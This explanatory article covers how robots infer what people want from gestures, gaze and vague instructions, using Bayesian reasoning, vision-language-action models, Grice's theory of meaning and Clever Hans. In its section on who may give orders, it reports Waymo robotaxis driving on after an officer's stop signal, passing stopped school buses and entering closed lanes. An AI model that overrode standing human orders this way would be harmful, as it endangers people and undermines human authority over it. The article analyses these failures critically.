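# How robots infer what people want from gestures, faces and incomplete instructions

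## What the robot has to work out

Intent inference means using what a person says and does to work out what she wants a machine to do. It is one of the problems in human–robot interaction, the field that studies how people and robots communicate and work together. People seldom spell out what they want, even to one another. They nod, point, glance, frown and speak in half-sentences, and they expect the other person to infer the rest from the situation. A robot working among people has to infer it from camera images and sound.

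A woman is kneading dough at a kitchen table, and both her hands are covered in it. On the counter across the room, a phone is ringing, a pan on the hob is about to boil over, and there is a closed jar of flour. She says "Could you get that?" to a household robot and nods towards the counter. She wants the robot to take the pan off the heat.

The robot has to work out what movement she made, what she meant by it and what she wants. With a camera and good tracking software, it can determine that her head turned towards the counter, dipped and came up again. What she meant depends on convention and the situation, because people use the same dip of the head to agree, to greet someone or to point at something. Some movements carry no message. If she wipes her forehead with her wrist, she may just be hot. What she wants depends on facts that a camera can't record.

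A robot can answer one of these questions correctly and still get the next one wrong. It might track the head perfectly but take the nod for a yes. Or it might work out that the nod points at the pan and that the sentence asks for help with it, then carry the pan, still bubbling, across the kitchen and set it down beside the dough, which isn't what she wants. A robot can also do what she wants without understanding anything she said. It might miss the nod altogether but detect foam under the lid and take the pan off the heat because of a built-in rule about pans. Anyone who scored only the outcome would count that as a success, which is a good reason to test the steps separately.

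In practice the answers also inform one another. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, divide the research into work that infers a person's goals and work that predicts her movements. They concede that the boundary is blurry, because some systems guess the goal first and use it to predict the path of the hand, while others classify the motion first and infer the goal from it. They also warn that "intention" is ill-defined in their field. It can mean an overall strategy (who does which share of the work), the goal of an activity (attach this leg to the table) or a point in space (put the tool there). In the kitchen those would be three different things to infer, and a robot might correctly infer where she wanted the pan put down without inferring why.

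### Words, directives and wishes

The *literal content* of an instruction is what its words mean by the rules of the language alone. "Could you get that?" is literally a question about ability, so a robot could truthfully answer "Yes" and stay where it was. The literal content also doesn't specify which object the speaker means by "that".

A *directive* is a communication meant to get someone to do something or refrain from doing it. The woman's sentence and nod form a single directive, because the robot needs the sentence to know that she is making a request and the nod to know which object she means. Her *wish* is what she wants to happen in this situation, whether or not she has said it. Here, she wants the pan taken off the heat before it boils over.

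She also expects the robot to move the pan without splashing boiling water, and not to read the messages on her phone, which lies next to the hob with its screen lit. These are *unstated directives*, things a person wants done or not done that her words and signals do not spell out but that she expects the other party to understand. If the robot splashed her, she would say that it had done the job badly, not that she had forgotten to ask it to be careful.

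Some wishes are not directives of either sort. She might also be glad if someone answered the phone, without expecting the robot to infer this from what she said. If the robot lets the phone ring, it has not disobeyed her, even though it has left one of her wishes unmet.

### Weighing the evidence

Since the robot cannot observe a wish, the most it can do is assign probabilities to the possible ones and revise them as evidence comes in. The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule. The *prior* is the probability that the robot gives to each possible wish before a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability it gives afterwards. The rule connects them:

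P(wish | evidence) = P(evidence | wish) × P(wish) / P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". The likelihood, P(evidence | wish), is the probability that she would say and do just this if she had that wish. The robot multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by their sum so the results add up to one.

This calculation uses invented numbers for the kitchen. The pan has the highest starting probability because it is the most urgent. The phone has the highest likelihood because English speakers commonly say "get that" about a ringing phone.

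| What she may want | Prior | Likelihood of these words and this nod | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone answered | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.43 |
| Pan off the heat | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.51 |
| Flour jar opened | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.06 |

The pan is barely ahead. Now the phone stops ringing, and she keeps looking at the counter. The robot treats the old posterior as its new prior and repeats the step. If it gives her a 0.1 probability of still looking if she wanted the phone answered, and 0.7 if she wanted either of the other things, the pan rises to about 81% and the phone falls to about 10%. Robots that help disabled users by interpreting rough control inputs work similarly. Hoffman and colleagues describe a system by Jain and Argall that updates its belief about the user's goal at every time step, then acts on the most probable goal. It combines several sources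 of evidence, such as how near the arm is to each object and the user's nonverbal actions.

An advantage of this method is that anyone can see why the robot reached its conclusion. The method's weakness, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, is that the conclusion depends heavily on the designer's modelling decisions and the assumed prior. In the kitchen example, a modest change to the prior is enough to change the robot's conclusion. If the phone has a prior of 0.5 and the pan 0.4, perhaps because this woman usually takes her calls, the robot correctly calculates from the same words and nod that the phone is now most likely, at 64%.

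The likelihoods also change because people adapt to the machines around them, so an inference about a person soon goes out of date. If a robot twice brings a woman the phone when she wanted the pan, she will start saying "the pan".

The main alternative is to train a neural network to infer what the person wants directly from observations, so that nobody has to write down priors and likelihoods. Such a network can capture more complicated relations, but it needs a lot of data, good data about people are hard to collect, and the reasons for its answer are difficult or impossible to inspect. Bayes' rule is still a useful standard here because it shows what a sound judgement would have to take into account.

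Knowing the probable wish does not yet tell the robot which of its possible actions is best. For that it needs a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much it is wanted. Lifting the pan off the heat cleanly might score 10, doing so with boiling water on the floor −5, and letting the pan boil over −10. Suppose a designer wrote a simpler function, with 10 for "pan off the heat" and 0 for everything else. It would match the woman's wish word for word and leave out both of her unstated directives, and a robot that followed it would have no reason to prefer a careful lift to a careless one. (How a robot might learn better numbers by watching her is a problem in its own right.)

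### From a sentence to a movement

A *policy* is the rule that determines what a robot does based on what it observes. Most robots that researchers now build to follow spoken or written instructions use a large neural network as their policy. One kind of network, the vision-language model (VLM), takes images and text and answers in text. Given a picture of the kitchen and the woman's sentence, it might answer that she wants someone to take the pan off the heat. Another kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) stresses this difference in output. Engineers usually make a VLA by training a VLM further on robot data, so that what the model learned from the web about pans and phones carries over to handling them.

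In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write such a policy as π(A | I, ℓ, q), where I stands for the current camera images, ℓ for the instruction in words, q for the robot's measurements of its own joints and position, and A for the next short run of movements. The inputs don't include what the person wants. For that to affect the movement, either the network has to infer it from the images and words, or something else has to infer it first and put it into the instruction.

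According to their survey, most VLAs take in only the current moment, partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process and partly because policies trained on them can learn to rely on irrelevant cues. A nod is a change over time, but a single image of the woman shows only a head at an angle. A model that works from single images would need another component that processes video to detect the nod.

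Many current systems have separate components, usually one model to interpret what the person wants and another to control movement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, using the instruction "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London". A VLM, called the orchestrator, looks up the travel itinerary and the weather forecast, with the user's permission, and decides which clothes are suitable. It then sends the VLA instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA breaks each instruction into actions lasting a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and carries them out. The orchestrator checks whether each instruction has succeeded before it issues the next.

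With the same arrangement in the kitchen, the VLM would turn "Could you get that?" and the nod into a plain sentence, such as "take the pan off the hob", and the VLA would do the lifting. The result then depends heavily on that sentence. If it wrongly reads "pick up the phone", even a skilled VLA will pick up the phone. If it leaves out the splashing and the messages, the VLA has only its training and the camera image to fill the gap.

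Google DeepMind has kept this division in its newer systems. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLM that processes instructions, talks with people and plans, and a VLA that controls whole humanoid bodies. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planning model can hand over to any VLA, so the two models can come from different developers. The company released another VLA on 10 November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) claims that it improves dexterity, reliability and safety.

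Other developers divide interpretation and movement differently. Kadam and Parsa distinguish three designs: a single network that turns observations into actions, a slow and a fast network that train together and exchange internal signals that people cannot read, and a hierarchy in which the upper model passes down something readable, such as a sentence or a path. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) adds a third model, which predicts how the scene will develop and whether the robot is making progress. In *DSWAM* (2026) the interpreting model is optional. When it is off, the model that moves the arm receives the user's exact words, such as "Could you get that?"

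### Robots among people who did not train for them

In a factory, engineers can fix the task in advance and teach the staff which commands to use. They can't do this in homes, restaurants and shops, yet robots are now sold for all three. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports that sales of consumer robots rose by 37% in 2025 to almost 34.2 million, and sales of professional service robots by 24% to almost 250,000. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not project them to the whole industry. Only about 7,000 of the robots sold were full-size humanoids, the kind someone might ask to deal with a pan. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainers,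 researchers and collectors of training data.

Still, some of these machines already work in everyday settings and take instructions in ordinary language. Robot.com began selling a humanoid to restaurants, hotels and warehouses in June 2026. Its announcement, *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026), describes a VLA that reads an instruction in everyday language, looks at the scene and produces the arm and hand movements. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics sends humanoids to clean private homes. Human technicians supervise them remotely and do much of the interpreting. The company's chief executive told CBS News, in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, that the robot does not know where to vacuum and that people mostly direct this. Experts in the same report expect reliable housework to take at least five or ten more years. The kitchen scene is slightly ahead of the market. The American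 company 1X takes orders for a home humanoid, NEO, but blocks it from cooking at first, as SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports.

Robots' physical skills are improving quickly. Figure, another maker of humanoids, says its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them, against 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* lists the tasks as tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, all of which the robots had been trained to do elsewhere. These are the company's own results, and they show how well a robot carries out a known chore but little about how well it would work out which chore somebody wanted.

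Inferring what people want is part of alignment, the problem of getting machines to do what people intend. A robot that drops a pan lacks skill, and more practice at lifting pans may fix that. But if it smoothly answers the phone while the pan boils over, it has misunderstood which task the person wanted done, and more practice at either task won't help. The stronger and more independent the robot is, the more damage it can do before anyone notices the misunderstanding.

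## When a movement counts as a command

The woman in the kitchen means something by her nod, but wouldn't mean anything by wiping her forehead because she was hot. The philosopher Paul Grice tried to define this difference in *Meaning* (1957).

### Natural signs and signals

Grice distinguishes two uses of the word "mean". If a child's spots mean measles, then the child has measles, and nobody meant anything by the spots. Grice calls this natural meaning. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but the conductor means something by the rings and may be mistaken. Grice calls this non-natural meaning, and he thinks some gestures have it without being conventional in any ordinary sense.

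A frown can be a spontaneous, natural sign of displeasure, or someone can frown on purpose to convey displeasure. Onlookers will probably reach the same conclusion in both cases, but Grice argues that a deliberate frown conveys displeasure only if they take it as intended to do so. If they could see that someone was frowning on purpose but thought she was rehearsing for a play, they would have no reason to think her displeased.

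A *natural sign* is a movement or expression that is evidence of a person's state of mind, although she doesn't mean to communicate anything by it. A *signal* is a movement or expression she makes so that someone will recognise what she means. Natural signs can mislead, because people also wipe their foreheads when they have a headache.

In Grice's full account of non-natural meaning, the speaker intends to produce an effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognition of that intention. Grice reaches this condition by ruling out weaker ones. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder wants the detective to believe something, but he hasn't told the detective anything. It also isn't enough that the audience can see the intention. A child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she will help. She may well realise why the child is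 doing this, but the pallor would have worried her anyway.

A command is meant to produce an action. Grice contrasts a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way with one who stops it by waving. A driver will brake for a man in the road whatever the man intends, but the policeman who waves relies on the driver to realise that he wants the car to stop.

Grice adds that recognising the intention must give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause the response. He imagines a person who can't help blushing whenever he recognises a particular grunt, and denies that the grunt means anything. By that test, a person who holds a hand under an automatic tap isn't telling it to run. A robot that follows a fixed rule to brake when it detects a raised palm may be no different from the tap, and philosophers can argue about whether any machine acts for reasons. Grice's account mainly concerns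 what the person intends, so designers can use most of it without settling that question. Grice kept working on the account in papers from 1968, 1969 and 1982, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*.

### A shiver, a glance and a wave

Suppose the woman is now eating dinner beside an open window, and she shivers. The shiver is evidence that she wants to be warmer, but it isn't a command. It is weaker evidence that she wants the window shut, since she may like the fresh air and prefer to put on a jumper.

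If she fakes a shiver for the robot to see, whether she has given a directive depends on how she expects the shiver to work. She may hope the robot will think it is real and shut the window. In that case, like the man with the handkerchief, she has given no directive, although her performance is good evidence of what she wants. But if she hugs herself, shivers theatrically and looks straight at the robot so that it will see she is asking, she has given a directive, even though she isn't cold.

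In a case in between, she really is cold and simply stops hiding it when the robot comes in. Grice's verdict on the pale child implies that this isn't a directive either. She does hope for help, and a considerate robot would probably offer some, but she could not complain of disobedience if it didn't.

A diner's glance at the salt is usually a natural sign, which she doesn't intend as a message. She may want the salt, or she may only be checking that nobody has knocked it over. The glance becomes a directive if she catches the robot's attention and then looks at the salt, expecting the robot to understand that she is asking for it. Software that records only which object she looked at would store the same data in both cases.

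Finally, she waves to a friend in the street. The wave meets Grice's condition, but its audience is the friend, so it is neither a directive to the robot nor evidence of anything she wants the robot to do. If she were beckoning the friend in, that would be a directive to the friend, and the robot might infer that she would like the door opened. A robot therefore has to work out whom a signal is for as well as what it means.

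People settle such doubts by considering what would make sense in the situation. In Grice's example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire obviously doesn't want a bicycle pump.

### Clever Hans

A German horse called Hans gave people what they wanted without understanding them, like the robot that takes the pan off the heat because of a built-in rule. His owner, von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to read, calculate and tap out answers with his hoof. According to FutureLearn, a commission that included two zoologists, a psychologist, a horse trainer and a circus manager concluded in 1904 that there was no trickery. It then handed the investigation to a young psychologist, Oskar Pfungst.

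In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst compares trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When he showed Hans numbers on cards, the horse tapped 98% of them correctly if the questioner knew the number and 8% if not. In another test, two men each whispered a number into Hans's ear for him to add, so only the horse had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the answers, he got 29 of 31.

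Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he certainly could not. The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped.

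To confirm this, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. Hans started tapping whenever Pfungst stooped, even if he was only writing a note. When Pfungst told him to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. The movements also explained the small errors. If the jerk came slightly late, Hans drew back a hoof that was already on its way down, and it looked as if he had caught his own mistake.

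The questioners had given Hans a directive, to work out a sum and tap the answer. He responded instead to a natural sign of what they expected, and as long as that sign matched the correct answer, nobody could tell the difference from his score. A robot could pass a test of understanding in the same way if the engineer running the test always happened to lean towards the right object. Pfungst's remedies would work for robots too. Engineers could use a tester who doesn't know the answer, or change the cue without changing the message.

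### Explicit and implicit communication in robotics

Robotics researchers make a distinction similar to Grice's. In *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* (2005), Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues defined explicit communication as a deliberate attempt to share specific information, and implicit communication as information that the sender's behaviour conveys without her intending it to, such as where she is looking. Their distinction depends only on whether the sender shares the information on purpose. The pale child does, so by their definition it communicates explicitly, whereas Grice denies that it means anything in his sense.

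In one experiment the usual roles were reversed, and the robot gave cues for people to read. Volunteers used speech and pointing to teach Leonardo, a humanoid robot, the names of three coloured buttons, and then had it switch all the buttons on. For one group, Leonardo looked at whatever the person pointed to, followed her with its gaze and shrugged when it failed to understand. For the other group, it looked straight ahead except just before it pressed or pointed at a button, and it nodded or shook its head only in answer to direct questions.

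The researchers could use the videos of 18 of the 21 volunteers, nine in each group. People who saw the additional cues took an average of 101 seconds and their sessions contained an average of three errors, compared with 175 seconds and six errors for the others. The difference in time was largest in sessions with more than four errors, at 118 seconds compared with 401. When Leonardo missed a pointing gesture, people in the first group noticed at once that it was looking at the wrong button, while the others found out only when they asked it to do something with that button. In questionnaires, people in the first group said they understood the robot's state better, but they did not rate the interaction as more effective.

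The groups were small, and the experiment doesn't isolate natural signs. Leonardo's shrug looks much more like a signal than its gaze does, but the second group saw neither, so either might account for much of the time saved. In one session the robot nodded by accident after a participant had named a button. She thought it had learned the name, and she took longer than usual to discover that it hadn't. Breazeal and her colleagues left the reverse problem, getting a robot to read such cues from people, to other work.

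### Who is entitled to give the order

A robot can recognise a directive addressed to it and still have no duty to follow it. A dinner guest can ask the household robot for the salt, but she can't authorise it to read the owner's messages. Grice's account doesn't cover this, because it explains what a person means, not whether anyone has to obey her.

Driverless cars have to decide every day whether a gesture counts as a command. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that an officer directing traffic can override the signs and lights. A road worker normally has authority only over traffic passing the roadworks, and a bystander has none. Hogan asks what a robotaxi would do if someone who wasn't an officer waved it through a red light, but doesn't report that this has happened.

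The bystander's wave may still be worth acting on. Hogan notes that drivers wave one another ahead at stop signs and keep order by nodding and waving when the lights fail. Such a wave is evidence that the other driver will wait, and someone frantically waving a car to a halt may have seen a hole in the road. The car should weigh that evidence with everything else it detects. If an officer signals, it should comply even if it can't see the reason. The car also has to infer who has authority from cues such as uniforms and patrol cars, but a reflective vest isn't proof, since anyone can buy one.

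Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its cars in November 2026 because of a fault in how they responded to traffic officers. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It follows a crash on 8 May (AutoSpies, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*). In Tiền Phong's account, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the car recognised an officer's signal to stop and stopped at the line. Passing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo has linked no other collision to the fault. It finished updating the software on 6 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

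A test of whether the software could classify traffic gestures would have missed this fault, because the software classified the gesture correctly but didn't account for the order remaining in force. A robot can infer less from a person's shiver with every minute that passes, but an officer's order to stop applies until somebody with authority lifts it, whether or not the car can still see him.

An earlier recall covered Waymos that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on while the signal was still showing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, links this to features designed to keep the cars from holding up buses. The lights and stop arm are an explicit order to stay put, and should have outweighed a bus driver's usual preference for a clear road. According to The Straits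 Times, most of the violations the regulator is now investigating came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol ran a traffic break on a freeway near San Francisco so that officers could clear debris. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow traffic by weaving across all the lanes with their lights on. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo edged towards a gap between the patrol cars and hesitated, and a cruiser swerved to close the gap. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the car "ultimately complied", but in Grice's terms the police had stopped it by standing in its way. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he stayed behind the patrol cars because he could guess what the officers wanted.

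It is less clear why a Waymo stopped in Phoenix on 20 November. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* describes the car driving through the tape, but also quotes the company's account. According to Waymo, an officer had tied police tape across the car's path, the tape fell down and the car inched forward. The company says the officer then stepped in front of the car and signalled for it to stop, and it did. Because he did both at once, the incident doesn't show whether the car understood his hand signal or just detected a pedestrian.

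Signals can also conflict. In a Los Angeles incident reported in December 2025, a Waymo carrying passengers drove past a suspect on the ground while police had their guns drawn. It then slowed almost to a halt and briefly put on its right turn signal while officers shouted at it to keep moving. Jalopnik's *Waymo Robotaxi Casually Cruises Through Felony Stop In Progress* suggests that it may have been trying to pull over, as drivers normally do for police lights. It eventually drove on, but the account doesn't show that the shouting was the reason.

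The failures that regulators describe around road workers involve closed lanes rather than hand signals. Workers use cones to order drivers out of a lane, and they may be nowhere in sight when a car arrives. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says Waymos may have entered freeway construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zone or because they wrongly put avoiding other hazards first. Better perception would help only with the first problem. Rivers counts eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California has barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo has suspended freeway trips across the country.

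### Acting on signs that people did not mean to send

People disagree about whether a robot should also act on natural signs. Candon and Vázquez, in *Context2*, argue for using implicit feedback, the reactions people show without meaning to instruct the robot. People give it "freely", so a robot can learn from it without making extra work for them. Everyday experience also supports this view, since a good host who sees a guest shivering closes the window without waiting to be asked.

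Candon and Vázquez also show how easily a robot could get this wrong. If a cook smiles just after a robot hands her a spoon, she may be pleased with the help. If the robot has only been watching her, the same smile may mean she finds this awkward, and a robot that took it as encouragement would keep staring. Even useful help isn't always welcome. In their online study, 194 people played a version of *Space Invaders* with a computer-controlled partner that sometimes came over to shoot their enemies for them. The partner's help earned them points but did not reliably lead them to call the partner helpful or to like what it did.

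Grice's distinction suggests that a natural sign can change the robot's estimate of what a person wants, but that it isn't an order and shouldn't override one. If the woman has told the robot to leave the window open and then shivers, the robot can offer her a blanket. Shutting the window would override her order, the same mistake the cars made when they drove past the school bus.

That limit doesn't answer the objection about privacy. Someone who frowns on purpose chooses what to reveal and to whom, but she makes no such choice about a frown that escapes her. To catch it, the robot has to keep a camera on her face even when she has no business with it, and the same images may show that she is ill or bored with her guests. A defender could reply that the guests can see her face too, and that the robot can delete the images at once. But she has to trust the manufacturer to make it do so, and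 her guests aren't recording her in the first place. (European Union law already restricts emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.)

People might also start to guard their faces around a household robot, though this is still a guess. Pfungst found that questioners who knew about their head movements could suppress them, which made Hans fail, or use them to make him tap any number they liked. A robot that acts on frowns gives people a reason to hide some and fake others, and both make frowns less reliable evidence of what people want. Guarding is also hard for anyone who doesn't know what the robot responds to. Schillings, one of Hans's regular questioners, tried to throw the horse off but failed because he didn't know which movements mattered. Similarly, someone who doesn't know which expressions a robot uses would have to monitor all of them at home.

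## Pointing, gaze and other gestures

A robot that has recognised a movement as a signal meant for it must still work out what the person means. This is much harder for some gestures than for others.

### Kinds of gesture

*Pointing* gestures direct attention to an object, a place or a direction. People point with a finger, their eyes or their chin, or with a nod when their hands are busy. *Depicting* gestures imitate a shape or an action, as when someone twists one hand above the other to ask for a jar to be opened. *Emblems*, such as the thumbs-up, have a conventional meaning within a community and can replace words. *Rhythmic* gestures, or beats, keep time with speech and stress parts of it, but usually add nothing to its content.

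The psychologist David McNeill's influential classification is slightly different. Its four main types are pointing, beats, "iconic" gestures that depict concrete objects or actions, and "metaphoric" gestures that express abstract ideas (Deichler, Wang and colleagues, *Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents*, 2023). A household robot needs to recognise beats mainly so that it doesn't mistake them for instructions. For example, if a cook jabs her finger in time with a complaint, the robot shouldn't interpret the jabs as pointing.

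People usually give part of an instruction in words and part in gestures. For *NatSGLD*, Shrestha, Zha and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,143 commands in speech and gesture from 18 people directing a simulated robot in a kitchen. A hidden operator controlled the robot, but the participants thought it was autonomous, so they could talk to it as they would to a capable helper. In one of the researchers' examples, a person says "Cut that into pieces" while pointing at a potato to show what "that" means. If she says "Please stir that" and acts out the stirring, her hand movement also shows how fast or gently to stir.

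According to research that Deichler and colleagues cite, speakers prefer short descriptions when they can point and use longer ones when they can't. "Could you get that?" is therefore efficient, because the woman expects her nod to show what she means by "that".

### Why pointing is ambiguous

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein tells the reader to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, its colour and its number. The reader may make the same gesture each time. Wittgenstein is arguing against the idea that people could learn what words mean simply by having someone point at things and name them. If a teacher points to two nuts and says "two", the learner may think "two" is the name of that group of nuts.

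W. V. Quine made a related argument in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Pointing at the rabbit won't confirm that the word means "rabbit", because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of a rabbit and at a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Quine thought no amount of such evidence would leave only one correct translation.

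A household robot can ignore the difference between the pan and the collection of all its parts, because it can't lift one without the other. But it has to work out whether the woman means the pan, the lid, the hob underneath or the empty counter beside it, and her nod could look the same in all four cases.

A robot may not know which object a person is pointing at, and even if it does, it may not know what she wants done with it. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (2021) separates these problems, calling pointing "overloaded" because one gesture can pick out many different things, and "indirect" because there can be a big gap between what someone points at and what she means. Shrestha and colleagues recorded one participant who pointed at a pot on the right of the stove and asked the robot to boil some water. The robot was supposed to turn on the right-hand burner, which the participant had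 neither named nor pointed at.

### What shared experience adds

Wittgenstein thought that what happens before and after a pointing gesture determines whether someone has pointed to an object's shape or its colour. Experiments with infants support him. In *Infants Use Shared Experience to Interpret Pointing Gestures* (2009), Liebal, Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello had two adults each share a different activity with an infant, and then one adult pointed at an object. Infants aged 18 months responded according to the activity they had shared with that adult. Infants aged 14 months didn't, but they succeeded in a simpler version, in which the adult who pointed either had or hadn't shared a relevant activity with them. In later work that *Individual vs. Joint Perception* cites, young children used the context to decide whether an adult who pointed at a toy wanted them to put it away or examine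 it.

To do what the 18-month-olds did, a robot would have to remember what it had been doing and with whom. Suppose one person has been clearing the table with the robot and another has been baking with it. If the first points at a bowl, she probably wants it put away, but if the baker points at it, she probably wants it brought to her. A VLA that takes in only the current moment, as most do, couldn't tell the two requests apart.

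*Individual vs. Joint Perception* also models this kind of reasoning mathematically. It treats pointing as something a helper does to change another person's mind, and uses decision theory to calculate how useful that change would be. In Jiang, Stacy, Zhu and Gao's theory-of-mind model of relevance, which builds on a similar idea, the listener assumes that a cooperative speaker is drawing attention to something because knowing about it will help the listener act better.

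The reward function from the kitchen example shows how this could work. It gave 10 for lifting the pan off the heat cleanly and −10 for letting it boil over. The robot is on its way to the phone when the woman nods at the pan. If she means the pan is about to boil over, the robot can change course and raise the reward from −10 to 10, a gain of 20. If she means the pan is a pretty colour, the robot would carry on to the phone, and the gain is zero. So it should take the nod as a warning.

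This only works if the robot already has a good idea of what matters to the person, which is part of what it is trying to find out. The robot also needs sensible priors, because if it considered only the possible gain, it would treat every nod as an emergency.

### Calculating what the nod means

In the earlier Bayesian calculation, the words and the nod counted as one piece of evidence. Looking at the nod alone is useful because a robot can measure its direction.

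Seen from the table, the phone is at 0 degrees, the pan at 10 and the jar at 20. (At a distance of two metres, 10 degrees is about 35 centimetres.) The robot measures the nod at 12 degrees. Suppose its measurements have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so that about two-thirds of them fall within 10 degrees of the object the person means. The likelihood of the measurement is then proportional to

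exp(−d² / (2 × 10²))

where d is the angle between the nod and the object. The robot then combines this with the priors by Bayes' rule, as before.

| Object | Angle from the nod | Relative likelihood | Posterior with equal priors | Posterior with priors of 40%, 50% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 12° | 0.49 | 22% | 26% |
| Pan | 2° | 0.98 | 45% | 65% |
| Jar | 8° | 0.73 | 33% | 10% |

With equal priors, the pan is the most likely object, but a robot that chose it would be wrong more often than right. The jar comes second only because it is closer than the phone to the measured direction. The other priors reflect that the phone is ringing, the pan is about to boil over, and nobody has shown any interest in the flour. With these priors, the jar comes last and the pan's probability rises to 65%. The nod adds only 15 percentage points of that, since the pan was already at 50% before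 she moved.

A more accurate measurement, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, would raise the pan's probability to about 90% with the same priors. But a better camera can't remove all of the error, because some of it comes from the person. Deichler and colleagues recorded an actor pointing at targets in a motion-capture studio and found that neither arm ever lined up perfectly with the target, which agrees with earlier studies of pointing.

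The calculation also covers only which object she means, not what she wants done with it. If she means the pan, there might be a 90% chance that she wants it taken off the heat. The robot's confidence in the whole interpretation would then be 0.65 × 0.9, or about 58%. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### From "Put-that-there" to language models

In 1980 Richard Bolt described *"Put-that-there"*, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A person sat in front of a wall-sized display and moved coloured shapes by speaking and pointing. When the person said "that" or "there", the computer checked where their arm was pointing at that moment. The system already had a list of every shape and its position because it had drawn them, whereas a robot in a kitchen has to find the objects first.

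Many later robots used a fixed library that paired each gesture with one action, whatever the situation, and people had to learn which gestures the robot would respond to. Lin, Cui and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid both problems with a system called GIRAF, described in *Gesture-Informed Robot Assistance via Foundation Models*. They note that someone who points at a cup may want the robot to pick it up or to pour something into it.

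GIRAF puts the person's words and a description of her gesture on separate lines of text, which a large language model (GPT-3.5) uses to write a short program for the robot. If she says "Give me that tool" and points, the program first removes every object that isn't a tool. It then extends a line from her index finger and selects the tool closest to that line. Removing the other objects amounts to giving them a prior of zero, so the program wouldn't select a cup even if it were directly in line with her finger. Before the robot picks anything up, it moves its gripper to the object and asks whether it has found the right one.

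Eleven people tried the system on two tasks, in which they had the robot open one of 64 drawers in a cabinet or hand them one of several tools. Success rates were more than 70% higher than with a system that used language alone. But the researchers had chosen objects that are awkward to describe. People had to count a drawer's row and column to specify it in words, and many didn't know what the tools were called.

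Lin and colleagues also wrote 36 scenarios involving pointing, depiction, emblems and gestures that users define themselves. GIRAF planned the right action in 80.6% of them. People had already labelled the gestures for this test, so the language model received "thumbs up" rather than an image of a hand. Given that label, GIRAF could work out what the gesture meant for a robot whose gripper was above a cup. When the researchers instead described the hand, with the thumb pointing up and the fingers curled in, GIRAF failed in every scenario with an emblem.

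### EDITH: pointing and looking through smart glasses

*EDITH* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, June 2026) describes a robot that follows pointing and gaze with much less hand-written structure. The person wears smart glasses that film what is in front of her, track her eyes and record her speech. Software transcribes the speech and timestamps each word.

At regular intervals, a VLM, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, receives the latest 120 frames as a short video, with a marker on the spot where she was looking and captions timed to her words. From this it produces a list of tasks. Each task has an instruction, such as to pick up the red-handled driver and pass it to her, and a *keyframe*, the frame that shows most clearly which object she meant. If she hasn't asked for anything, the list is empty.

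The tasks go into a queue. A VLA takes the task at the front and turns it into movements, using the instruction, the keyframe and the robot's own cameras. It also keeps estimating the probability that it has finished. Once this passes 0.8, the VLA moves on to the next task. The two models run at the same time, so she can ask for something else while the robot is still busy.

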